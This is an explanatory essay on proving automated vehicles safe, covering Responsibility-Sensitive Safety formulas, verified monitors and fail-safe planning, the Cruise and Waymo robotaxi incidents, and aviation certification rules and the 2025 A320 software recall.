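Despite both results, a careless driver can still run into a car that follows RSS. The car can also cause a collision, in the ordinary sense of "cause". If it brakes sharply for a plastic bag, within the permitted maximum, a driver who is too close may hit it from behind. RSS holds that driver responsible, but the collision would not have happened if the car had kept going.

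A compliant car is never to blame by definition, because RSS holds road users responsible for a collision only if they did not respond properly. The proof also shows that when two cars that could see each other collide, at least one of them broke a rule. If something blocked their view, both may have followed the rules. Suppose a car follows another at a safe distance, and the one in front swerves at the last moment, revealing a stationary car. The follower may hit the stationary car without having broken any rule. The driver who swerved did break one, but was not in the collision.

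*Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023), which extends RSS proofs to junctions, separates the claim that no collision occurs if all vehicles comply with the rules from the claim that all vehicles do comply. Researchers prove only the first. The second is plausible for automated cars whose software enforces the rules, but false for human drivers. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) likewise notes that the proof needs constraints on every road user, not only the car itself.

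### The following distance

Suppose two cars are in the same lane and the front one brakes without warning. The formula for the safe gap uses these quantities:

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most that the rear car accelerates during that time.
- b is the least that it brakes afterwards.
- B is the most that the front car brakes.

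A car that brakes steadily at rate b from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops, so the front car travels at least v_f²/(2B). In the worst case, the rear car accelerates for the whole response time. It covers v_r ρ + aρ²/2, reaches a speed of v_r + aρ, and then needs another (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) to stop. To stop behind the front car, it needs a gap of at least:

d = v_r ρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

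If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

The formula compares only the places where the cars stop, so the proof also has to show that the cars don't collide earlier. It assumes b is less than B, so if the cars reach the same speed while braking, the front car is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the beginning or at the end.

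Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, during which it may accelerate at up to 2 m/s². It then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, while the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s².

| Part of the calculation | Metres |
|---|---|
| Rear car during its response time | 10.25 |
| Rear car while it brakes from 21 m/s | 55.1 |
| Front car while it brakes from 20 m/s | −25 |
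| Safe gap | 40.4 |

Suppose the front car's tyres are on a cleared track in the snow, while the rear car is slightly to one side, on ice, and can brake at only 2 m/s². The rear car needs about 110 metres to brake instead of 55, so the safe gap is 95.5 metres. If it was following at 40.4 metres, it hits the stationary front car at about 53 km/h. The theorem is still true, because it covers only cars that brake at 4 m/s² or more.

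If the road is equally slippery for both cars and neither can brake harder than 2 m/s², the safe gap is only 20.5 metres. The rear car is in danger when it has much less grip than the car in front. For a gap of 40.4 metres to be safe in the icy case, both cars would have to slow to about 44 km/h.

### Machine-checked versions

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote their proof by hand. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that they stated the rules without a formal logic, so nobody could derive the rules' consequences. It offers a version in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, in which a car is obliged to avoid aggressive driving and permitted to drive assertively.

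Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the RSS following distance with KeYmaera X, the theorem prover from the ACAS X work. Their invariant is that if both cars began braking now, the rear one at its minimum rate and the front one at its maximum, the rear one would stop behind the front one. They also proved a formula for the case where two cars are driving towards each other and both have to brake.

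They also proved that the distances are as short as possible. With any smaller gap, some sequence of permitted actions ends in a collision. Engineers who want cars to drive closer together therefore have to change an assumption or the response. For example, if the rear car never accelerates during its response time, the gap of 40.4 metres falls to 35 metres.

Strauss and Mitsch also translated the verified model into Python code and derived monitors from the proof. In one simulation, a faulty controller kept accelerating one step too long. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, early enough for braking to have prevented the collision. Their model doesn't cover sideways movement or tyre friction.

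Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff report in *Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP* that they used the proof assistant Isabelle to correct and generalise the handwritten proof, and that an improved driving strategy can be as safe with shorter distances. This is compatible with Strauss and Mitsch's result, which applies to the original response.

They also listed assumptions that readers of RSS could easily miss:

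- Sensors give every road user's exact position, speed and acceleration.
- The car moves exactly as its chosen acceleration dictates, without resistance or faults.
- The software never mistakes one kind of road user for another, such as a pedestrian for a car.
- All drivers follow the same strategy.
- Everyone stays on the lanes.

*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) builds RSS into a Simplex architecture, using the distance condition as the monitor and the proper response as the fallback. A goal-aware extension by Hasuo and colleagues requires the response to reach a goal as well as avoid a collision. For example, a car with a fault may need to change lanes safely to reach the hard shoulder and stop there. Braking in its lane would satisfy the original rule but leave the car in traffic.

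### Friction, slopes and brakes

The formula takes b and B as given. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines what determines their values on a real road. Intel supported the work and employed Weast, but the results are unfavorable to RSS.

Braking depends on grip, which the coefficient of friction μ measures, and on the slope. With g for the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²), a car going down a slope of angle θ can brake at no more than:

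g × (μ cos θ − sin θ)

With μ at 0.5, typical of a poor wet surface, a car can brake at 4.9 m/s² on the flat. On a 10% descent it can brake at only 3.9 m/s², less than the 4 m/s² in the example. Bends also reduce braking, because the tyres need some of their grip to turn the car. With the same μ, a car travelling at 20 m/s on a flat bend with a radius of 130 metres can brake at about 3.8 m/s².

The car's own braking may also be weaker than the figure its software uses. Its brakes can overheat, get wet in a puddle or wear out, and cold or worn tyres grip less. The front car may stop faster than expected if its owner has fitted better brakes or tyres. Koopman and colleagues even mention the strength of the driver's leg. A weather service can report average conditions on a stretch of road, but the braking distance depends on the patches of tarmac under the tyres.

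They also found that the formula misses a collision that can happen when the rear car can brake harder than the front one (b is greater than B). Suppose the rear car is travelling at 30 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², while the front car is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at only 4 m/s². The response time is half a second, and the rear car doesn't accelerate during it. The formula gives a safe gap of 21.25 metres, but the rear car closes in by 23.5 metres before it slows to the front car's speed. If the cars start 22 metres apart, they therefore collide while both are still moving.

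The original proof is correct because it assumes b is less than B. But an engineer who adjusted B to suit a heavy lorry with weak brakes could break that condition without noticing. Koopman and colleagues extended the formula to cover this case.

### Why cars can't assume the worst

One response is to set b very low and B very high. Koopman and colleagues calculated the safe gap for two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with the worst values in each range. These are some of their results in metres, with braking in multiples of g:

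| Front car's braking | Rear car brakes at 0.05 to 0.1 g | Rear car brakes at 0.3 to 0.4 g | Rear car brakes at 0.6 to 1 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 g | 621 | 26 | 2 |
| 0.7 to 1 g | 695 | 100 | 41 |
| Over 1 g | 727 | 132 | 72 |

A car that always allowed for the worst combination would stay 727 metres behind the one in front, even on a dry summer day. With cars 5 metres long, a lane would carry about 120 an hour, compared with about 2,000 at a gap of 41 metres. Other drivers would also keep moving into the gap.

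Even 727 metres might not be enough in a case that Koopman and colleagues describe, a steep valley with ice at the bottom. The front car slides down one side and part of the way up the other, then slides backwards into the car behind. The formula doesn't rule out this collision, because it assumes that the front car never moves backwards.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a higher B makes the assumption about the front car true more often but also makes the driving more timid. If B were infinite, a car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and the gap in the 20 m/s example would grow from 40 to 65 metres. They argue that regulators should set the values, and that these could differ for wet roads, ice and snow.

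RSS therefore replaces the worst possible behaviour with the worst that a careful driver should reasonably expect. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives the example of a comet that hits the front car and stops it instantly. This is physically possible, but the proof leaves it out because nobody would blame the driver behind.

The comet is an easy case, and most of the difficult ones are more ordinary. Ice on a bridge in January is foreseeable, so a car can't reasonably assume full grip there, even if ice is rare. A boulder that falls onto the road is harder to classify, and the answer may depend on whether the road has warning signs.

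Hasuo singles out the industry standard IEEE 2846 among efforts to build on RSS. The standard lists the reasonably foreseeable behaviour that a safety model must make assumptions about, such as how hard the car in front might brake, but it doesn't set the values. Two manufacturers could therefore follow it while assuming different maximum braking rates for that car, such as 6 and 9 m/s². In the 20 m/s example, these assumptions give safe gaps of about 32 and 43 metres.

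Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the car's operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it is meant to drive, into parts such as flat, dry roads and icy hills. Engineers prove safety in each part using only that part's worst values, so the car can follow more closely when conditions are good. Software selects the part that applies, using evidence such as the temperature, the map and an occasional brake test. On a freezing night, it could switch to the icy settings before the car reaches a bridge.

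Koopman and colleagues concede that this might seem only to move the uncertainty elsewhere. Moving it helps, because engineers can measure how often the software chooses wrongly, and a cautious default limits the harm. But the software still has to identify possible ice before the car drives onto it.

### Pedestrians and hidden areas

RSS covers pedestrians by giving them routes, priorities and limits on how they move. On a residential street, pedestrians have priority. If one is standing in the road, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that she may accelerate in any direction at 2 m/s² for half a second and then slows down at the same rate. She covers 25 centimetres while speeding up and another 25 while stopping, so the car must be able to stop at least 50 centimetres from where she was standing.

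This assumes that she notices the car and stops. A child who runs after a ball and keeps accelerating at the same rate covers 2.25 metres in a second and a half, ending up far outside the circle. The car would have to respond again as the child moved, and by then it might be too close to stop.

At a crossing with a red light for pedestrians, the car has priority and may assume that people on the pavement will stay there. The car must brake if someone steps out far enough ahead, but under RSS it is not responsible for hitting someone who steps out too late. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that the car can drive at a normal speed without taking precautions against someone stepping out.

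Suppose a car approaches a crossing at 50 km/h and someone steps out 15 metres ahead. With a response time of half a second and braking at 8 m/s², the car hits them at about 30 km/h. If it had slowed to 30 km/h before the crossing, it would have stopped with more than 6 metres to spare. RSS does not require the car to slow down in advance, even if the person at the kerb is looking at a phone.

Hidden areas raise the same problem as icy roads. A driver who assumed that a car could come round a blind corner at any speed could never pull out of a side road. RSS therefore lets the driver assume a maximum speed for hidden vehicles. If the driver can see 50 metres of the main road and the assumed maximum is 20 m/s, a hidden car needs at least 2.5 seconds to arrive. At 30 m/s, it could arrive in 1.7 seconds. Once another road user comes into view, the driver must respond in the usual way, whatever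 that road user's speed.

RSS similarly allows the driver to assume that a child behind a parked car will not dash out. Koopman and colleagues agree that cars can't treat every parked vehicle as though it hid a running child, because traffic would never move. They suggest adjusting the assumption to the evidence. The risk is low in the middle of the night and higher when children are nearby, and if a ball rolls into the road, the car should slow to a crawl.

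### Blame and harm

RSS's defenders can argue that no car could guarantee more while it shares the road with people who make mistakes. The surrounded car on the motorway shows that an unconditional promise would be false. Engineers can, however, build a set of duties into a car, and courts can apply those duties to a crash. Hasuo adds that manufacturers face unpredictable claims while the limits of their responsibility are unclear, which could keep useful cars off the road. The fifth rule also gives a car some responsibility for avoiding crashes that other people's mistakes would cause, so it can't just carry on and let the other driver take the blame.

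The objection is that passengers and pedestrians care about whether they get hurt. Suppose one fleet of cars has ten injury crashes per million kilometres and is never to blame, while another has four and is to blame for one of them. Only the first fleet's record is consistent with the RSS guarantee, but most people would be safer with the second. A car that brakes abruptly and often could easily belong to the first fleet.

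Blame also depends on parameters that someone has to choose. If regulators lower the assumed speed of hidden vehicles, some crashes that would have been the car's fault become the other driver's. Manufacturers benefit from assumptions that reduce their liability, which is a good reason for them not to set the values alone. Assigning blame is even harder when the cause is ice the council didn't clear or oil a lorry spilled.

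Freedom from blame is not a sufficient requirement, although the defenders are right that any proof about traffic needs assumptions about other people, which limit what it can promise. A regulator could require a car to obey RSS and also measure its injury rate, including crashes for which others were to blame. Both matter because, as in the crossing example, a car can meet its duties under RSS and still be involved in an injury that an easy precaution, not required by RSS, would have prevented.

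### RSS as a model for provably safe AI

Some advocates of provably safe AI cite RSS as a small example of their approach. In their scheme, engineers verify the car's basic software and measure how often its sensors fail. A neural network drives, but a simple verified gate blocks any command that RSS forbids.

Advocates of RSS first claimed that cars following it would "have" accidents only if their sensors were wrong. Critics replied that this is false, because the road may be more slippery than the car estimates, the software may misread a junction from accurate data, and pedestrians don't follow RSS. The advocates then changed "have" to "cause" and added assumptions about pedestrians and freak events. The new claim is closer to the theorem, but it is still too strong if "cause" has its ordinary meaning. A car that slides into another because its software missed the ice has caused the accident,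 even if its sensors were perfect.

Critics also expect that the gate would either block so much that the car couldn't drive well or allow actions that nobody can prove safe. The gate is feasible for following distance, because the check involves a few measurements and one formula. The fifth rule is much harder to check, because it requires searching for a way out of a danger that someone else has created. Like any monitor, the gate also can't react to a cyclist whom the car's sensors and software have missed.

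"Guaranteed safe AI" is a broader proposal along these lines. It combines a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI's actions meet the specification. Critics argue that safety in an open world can't be proved, because the system would have to recognise every situation its model leaves out. One critic suggested calling the approach "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions, and some supporters welcomed the idea. The proposal is still a research programme. Its hardest task is to write a specification for systems that do much more than drive, for which there is no equivalent of the highway code.

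## Driverless cars: proofs of a safe stop, and stops that did harm

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety gives every driver duties that hold on any road. Online verification instead checks each planned movement while the car is driving, and allows it only if the car can still reach a safe stop afterwards. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) describes a trial of an early version on an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University, and Althoff's group in Munich has since developed the method for city traffic. The proof relies on the premise that a car standing still in a suitable place is safe. Two events in San Francisco, involving cars from Cruise and Waymo, tested that premise.

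### Predicting every legal movement

Most planning software works from what other road users will probably do, which fails when somebody does something less likely. Planning for everything physically possible is too cautious, because an oncoming car could always swerve across the line, and a driverless car that planned for this could never drive past one on a two-lane road. Koschi (2021), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning*, therefore considers every movement that is both physically possible and legal.

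The software first computes each road user's reachable set from limits on speed and acceleration, then removes the movements that traffic rules forbid. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) takes its rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. It assumes that drivers do not reverse, leave the road or change into a lane for oncoming traffic. It also assumes that they keep a safe distance behind the driverless car and exceed the speed limit by no more than a set factor. Pedestrians are assumed to stay off the road except at crossings, along its edge, or when they are already walking towards it.

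With this order of work, if engineers forget a traffic rule, the car is too cautious but no less safe, because the software rules out too few movements and the car prepares for other road users to make some that are illegal. The engineers who forgot the hose in the water-tank example got a proof that guaranteed too much. Online verification can also guarantee too much if somebody breaks a rule on the list.

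### A path to a stop at all times

An ordinary planner proposes a path several seconds long. The verifier checks only the first part and computes a fail-safe path from the end of that part to a standstill. Neither may cross ground that another road user could legally occupy at the same time. If the first part fails this check or the verifier cannot find a fail-safe path in time, the car continues on the last verified path, which also ends in a standstill.

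Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and can brake at 4 m/s², so it needs 12.5 metres to stop. A verifier checks the car's planned path every 0.6 seconds, and a cyclist could legally reach a point 20 metres ahead. In the first plan, the car drives on for 0.6 seconds and then brakes, stopping after 6 + 12.5 = 18.5 metres, so the verifier accepts it. By the next check, the car has covered 6 metres. Driving on for another 0.6 seconds before braking would bring it to a stop at 24.5 metres, beyond the point the cyclist could reach, so the verifier rejects the new plan. The car brakes as the first plan requires and stops 1.5 metres short of that point.

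The proof is by induction. The car starts out parked, which is safe. At each check it either gets a new verified path or keeps its old one, and both end in a safe stop. As with other forms of runtime assurance, nobody has to verify the planner, which can be a neural network. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff start the fail-safe path at the last moment it would still work, so it interferes as little as possible. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) adds fail-safe paths to another planning system, in which each driving behaviour must supply one along with its planned path.

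### Recorded traffic and a real BMW

Pek and colleagues used a BMW to record three scenes in city traffic: a left turn at a junction, a pedestrian who crosses while looking at his phone, and a lane change. They then ran the verifier on the recordings, so the real car never followed the verifier's commands. Each check took 177 milliseconds on average.

The simulated car had no collisions. At the junction, the verifier rejected the planned turn for about three seconds, and the fail-safe path held the car back until a cyclist had passed. In the pedestrian scenario, the car followed its fail-safe path through three checks in a row. During the lane change, it always had a fail-safe path but never needed one.

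The researchers also tried a planner that ignored all other traffic. The car still hit nobody, and in the pedestrian scene it was slightly faster on average than with the normal planner (6.36 m/s compared with 6.09). At the junction it braked at up to 6 m/s². This is a demanding test of the planner's part in the argument, but it covered only three scenes, and people in a recording cannot react to the simulated car. A real driver behind it might not have expected such hard braking.

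Pek and Althoff also ran 127 experiments with the BMW under the verifier's control, and the car avoided a collision in all of them. The obstacles included a foam car, a foam pedestrian and a simulated car that cut in and braked. In some runs, the researchers made the planner weave and choose random speeds.

To find out how often the verifier would intervene in ordinary traffic, they replayed four drives by a human on a 17 km route, treating the human's driving as the planned path. In the drive with the most interventions, the verifier made 6,157 checks and called for the fail-safe path in 101 of them:

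| Reason for the intervention | Checks |
|---|---|
| **Justified** | **47** |
| Human driver too close to the car in front | 26 |
| Too much uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 |
| Pedestrian suddenly entering the road | 3 |
| **Unnecessary** | **54** |
| Right-of-way rule missing from the model | 33 |
| Failure of the program that calculates the path | 14 |
| Car ahead leaving the mapped area | 7 |

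The missing right-of-way rules made the car too cautious, as expected from the method. The longest unnecessary intervention lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by 30%. A driver following closely might notice the slowdown, although Pek and Althoff expect that passengers hardly would.

### When someone breaks the law

If another driver enters a lane illegally, the software stops ruling out that movement for that driver. It then predicts the driver's movements again and looks for a new fail-safe path, which may not exist. For example, if an oncoming car crosses the line and stops 10 metres ahead of a car that needs 12.5 metres to brake, only swerving can prevent a collision, and the next lane may be full. As with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the guarantee is then only that the car will not be to blame for a collision.

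In the pedestrian scene, the researchers relaxed the rule against jaywalking for the man with the phone before he stepped out, so the first fail-safe path already allowed for him. A car on the road would need software that recognises inattentive people, or a policy of relaxing the rule for everyone in certain places, as Pek and colleagues suggest for roads near schools. The scene shows that the method works when somebody makes the right exception in time. If the software had waited until he broke the rule, the car would have had less room to stop.

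Koschi also describes a way to reduce the car's exposure to other people's violations. An overtaking car reaches a point after which it can no longer drop back safely, and only later a point from which it is certain to finish safely. Between the two, another driver's violation can make a collision unavoidable. The planner can favour paths on which this stretch is short or absent.

### Why a stopped car counts as safe

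Pek and colleagues define legal safety as a condition that has to hold at every time t from the start of the drive:

occ(x(t)) ∩ (L(t) ∪ Q) = ∅

Here x(t) is the car's state and occ(x(t)) is the ground it covers. L(t) is all the ground that other road users could legally cover, and Q is everything outside the road. The formula means that occ(x(t)) never overlaps L(t) or Q. Once the car has stopped in a suitable place, nobody may legally drive into it, so the condition holds indefinitely.

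The car's map marks areas where the car must not stop. The researchers give the right-hand lane, well away from a junction, as an example of a good place to stop. Koschi criticises "passive safety", a robotics standard that requires only that a machine be at rest when a collision occurs, because a car can stop in a way that leaves others no chance to avoid it.

But the formula measures only overlap, so a stationary car that blocks an ambulance satisfies it. If the car has already hit someone and is still touching them, the formula is false whether the car stays put or drives on, so it does not favor staying put. The Cruise and Waymo events involved these two omissions. Neither company claimed to have formally verified its cars, so the events do not refute any proof.

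### Cruise, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* and Fortune (2024) report what followed, drawing on an investigation that Cruise commissioned:

1. The impact, one car length ahead in the next lane, threw the woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi.
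2. The robotaxi's sensors detected the other car's collision, and it slowed slightly a fraction of a second before hitting her.
3. It ran over her and stopped.
4. Its software classified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over.
5. It dragged her 20 feet (about 6 metres), pinned underneath, before stopping again.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the car dragged the woman at up to about 7 mph, so the dragging must have lasted at least about two seconds. She survived with severe injuries.

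According to Fox Business, the engineering consultancy Exponent, which carried out the technical analysis, found that the software lost track of where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. Without these errors, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there.

Pulling over is sensible after a scrape, because a car standing in a traffic lane can cause another crash. In simplified form, the rule was:

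side impact ⇒ pull over

The missing condition concerns the person:

side impact ∧ nobody under or against the car ⇒ pull over

any other collision ⇒ stay still

In Jackson's terms, the software followed its specification, as the Airbus's software did at Warsaw. The false statement about the world was that nobody is under the car whenever the software registers a side impact.

Adding the condition would not have been enough. The software had not located the woman, so if it treated "no person detected" as "nobody there", the car would still have pulled over. The car would have had to stay still until the software had positive evidence that the space was clear.

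Online verification would probably not have prevented either part of the harm. A person thrown by a car can move much faster than the 2 metres per second that Pek and Althoff set as the maximum speed for pedestrians, so their prediction does not cover the first impact. The pullover path could also have passed verification, because the verifier would have checked it only against road users the car was tracking, and by then the car had lost track of the woman.

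Luu, who summarised the investigators' report, notes that California suspended Cruise's licence for driverless operation on 24 October. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded after a crash. Fortune reported that Cruise had at first told some regulators only that the car stopped after hitting the woman, which described a fallback that had worked. The law firm that led the investigation found no proof that staff intended to mislead anyone. In its statement on the findings, Cruise acknowledges that staff played, or tried to play, a video that included the dragging, but did not mention the dragging aloud.

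### Waymo, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic signals across a large part of San Francisco, and many Waymo robotaxis stopped in the street. Some blocked junctions that were already congested. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes send staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and some cars waited too long for an answer.

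A calculation with invented numbers shows why the rule failed so abruptly. Suppose ten people answer requests and each answer takes 30 seconds, so they can handle 20 a minute. If five requests arrive each minute, no car waits long. If 40 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute, and after ten minutes 200 cars are waiting. The next car to send a request will wait ten minutes.

A proof about one car could take as an environment assumption that a person answers within, say, a minute. This would be true at a single junction without power, but it becomes false in a city-wide power cut because other cars in the fleet also need answers, and a model of one car leaves them out. Each car could also satisfy the overlap condition while it waited, even if together they closed a road. To find the problem, engineers would have had to model the fleet and the staff, and require that traffic can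 get through.

Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and would improve its emergency procedures and its work with the fire and police services. The same month, it issued a recall because its robotaxis had passed stopped school buses. Passing the buses was a different kind of failure, because the cars broke a well-known rule.

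### Checking a whole trip

A car can avoid every collision and still fail to finish its trip, so Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, propose a monitor that checks for both problems. The trip's specification lists the checkpoints the car must pass, its goal, the areas it must avoid and its remaining fuel. Before the car carries out a command, the monitor simulates the next few steps. If they would lead to danger or make the trip impossible, the monitor rejects the command, and a fallback slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

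Tsai and Hariri tested this in a driving simulator by giving the car faulty commands, such as one to skip a checkpoint. Each method had 108 runs:

| Method | Trips completed | Runs in which it detected the fault |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 0% |
| Monitor for collisions and road margins (Simplex) | 44% | 0% |
| Monitor for the current state of the trip | 44% | 41% |
| Monitor that looks ahead at safety and the trip | 73% | 59% |

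The collision monitor found nothing because skipping a checkpoint is not dangerous. The third monitor found many faults but saved no more trips, since it often reacted too late. Looking ahead helped considerably, though more than a quarter of trips still failed. The test also favours the new monitor, because the researchers chose exactly the kinds of fault it checks for.

A monitor like this might have detected that a Waymo car stuck at a dark junction would not finish its trip. But its specification covers only that trip, so a fire engine stuck behind the car would not count as a failure. The fallback, which slows the car, could also make the blockage worse.

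### Crash rates and new rules

Defenders of these companies can argue that the overall record matters more than rare failures. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found that the driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. Waymo employs the researchers, and such crashes were rare enough that the true reduction could be much smaller, but this is still substantial evidence that the cars injure fewer people. A city that banned them because of the power cut could end up with more injuries.

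The record is less informative about deaths. Koschi cites an estimate that a fleet would have to drive 7.99 billion km to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is 20% better than that of human drivers. Waymo's study covers about 1% of that distance. Crash rates also leave out obstruction. A car that delays an ambulance by five minutes adds miles to the record but no crash, so cities need to count blocked roads separately.

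Another reply is that the companies learned from both events. Cruise changed what its cars do after a crash, and Waymo changed how its cars cross dark junctions. A company can update a whole fleet at once, which nobody can do with human drivers. But the new rules also need conditions. A car that always stays still after hitting something could remain on a railway crossing with a train approaching. If Waymo's cars request confirmation less often, they will block fewer junctions, but people will catch fewer of their mistakes.

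## What certification rules ask about unforeseen conditions

After something went wrong, Cruise and Waymo changed how their cars behave. Certification rules also apply earlier, when a company must show a regulator that its product is safe enough to use. The main rules for aircraft, cars and medical devices do not require formal verification. They differ in how much a proof can count toward certification, and in what a manufacturer must do about conditions it did not foresee.

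### What a proof can replace in an aircraft

Regulators mainly use DO-178C, a document from the American standards body RTCA, to approve airliner software. It sorts software into five levels by the harm a failure could do. Developers have to meet 71 objectives at Level A, where a failure could cause a crash, and none at Level E, where a failure has no effect on safety.

Many of the objectives call for reviews and tests against requirements. A supplement, DO-333, lets a formal proof replace some of these. Suppose a requirement limits the rudder to 10 degrees at high speed. A developer would normally test this with a selection of speeds and pedal positions, but DO-333 lets the developer prove instead that the limit holds for every combination. The developer must still run some tests on the real computer, because a proof about a program does not show that the program works on it.

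The company seeking approval must show that the notation used in its proof has an exact mathematical meaning and that the method never reports a false property as proved. It must also describe and justify every assumption. DO-333's examples are assumptions about the computer and about the range of the data.

DO-178C starts from the system's requirements. Another guide, ARP4754, covers whether those requirements are the right ones. It calls for developers to validate them for correctness and completeness, and to state and justify the assumptions behind them. The false claim about wheels and runways in the Warsaw landing logic is the kind of error to look for at this stage.

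### Proofs that software has no run-time errors

In 2003 Astrée, a program developed at the École normale supérieure in Paris, proved that the Airbus A340's primary flight-control software contained no run-time errors. A run-time error is an operation that a program cannot carry out properly, such as dividing by zero, reading past the end of a list or producing a number too large to store. Analyzing the software's 132,000 lines of code took 80 minutes on a PC. Airbus then used Astrée on the A380's flight-control software before that aircraft first flew in 2005.

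Astrée tracks ranges of values through a program instead of single values. Suppose a program divides the altitude in feet by 1,000, drops the remainder, and looks up the result in a table numbered from 0 to 50. If the altitude is between 0 and 45,000 feet, the result is between 0 and 45, so the lookup always stays within the table. As with reachable sets, the ranges can be too wide and cause false alarms, but Astrée does not miss errors of the kinds it covers.

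The altitude range is an assumption. If a faulty sensor reports 60,000 feet, the program tries to read entry 60, which does not exist. Engineers can remove the assumption by making the program reject readings above 45,000 feet and running the analysis again. But Astrée does not check whether entry 37 contains the right number, or whether the aircraft should be using the table at all, so software that followed the Warsaw logic exactly could pass.

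### The A320 recall of 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 22 of the 124 people on board suffered minor injuries, according to the investigators' account as copied by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent database. The crew diverted to Tampa. According to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigators, the drop lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and it probably happened during a switchover between the elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which help control pitch and roll.

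On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls need. Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025) traced the weakness to ELAC B computers running software version L104. In the worst case, the elevator could move by itself and overload the aircraft's structure. The same day, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) required airlines to return to an earlier version, L103+, before the next flight.

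Kammel and Philip (2025), in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident*, reported a fleet of about 6,000 jets, a significant number of which might need the fix. The American directive, published in the Federal Register (2026), covers 2,007 aircraft, an estimated 550 of which needed the change.

The new software, L104, was part of an effort to improve safety. Airbus's alert links it to a programme, described in Airbus's *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026), that aims to keep the autopilot and the automatic limits on dangerous manoeuvres available more of the time.

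The solar explanation is doubtful. The University of Surrey, which studies the effects of radiation on aircraft electronics, said the aircraft would have met only normal radiation levels for its altitude that day. Levels rose sharply 12 days later. STCE's *Single Event Upset*, from a Belgian centre for solar research, reports that most specialists suspect a cosmic ray instead. ICAO's *Responding to Space Weather (Solar Radiation) Vulnerability* (2025), a paper from the UN aviation agency's Asia and Pacific office, states that solar radiation was elevated but gives no measurements.

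The investigation is still open. The NTSB released a preliminary report on 29 January 2026, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. The investigators describe a concern with the design of the ELAC software as a possible contributing factor, and they have sent other components to their manufacturers for testing. In July, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency order and allowed airlines to install other approved versions as well as L103+. It still calls the ELAC malfunction a possible contributing factor and does not mention radiation.

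None of these documents states that anyone had formally verified L104. Airbus used Astrée on the A340 and A380, but those are different aircraft with different software, so that use does not show whether L104 was verified.

### Why a proof does not cover a flipped bit

Computers store numbers as bits, each 0 or 1. A fast particle can flip a bit, and engineers call this a single event upset. Suppose a program limits the elevator command to 10 degrees and then sends it. A proof about the source code shows that the program never sends more than 10, because no instruction between the two steps changes the number. In eight bits, a command of 8 is 00001000. If a particle flips the second bit from the left between the two steps, the number becomes 01001000, and the program sends a command of 72 degrees.

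The proof assumes that a stored number stays the same until the program changes it. Engineers might not think to write this down because it is so basic to what the instructions mean. Under DO-333, the company has to justify this assumption about the computer with evidence from outside the proof.

In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026), who helped write DO-178C, describes the usual protections against bit flips. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits to help detect and repair a flip, but it does not protect numbers inside the processor. The main protection is to have several computers do the same calculation. With three, the two correct results outvote a corrupted one. On the A380's landing-gear system, which Daniels worked on, the software also kept three copies of critical data, one of them with every bit reversed. If a particle damaged one copy, the software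 restored it from the others.

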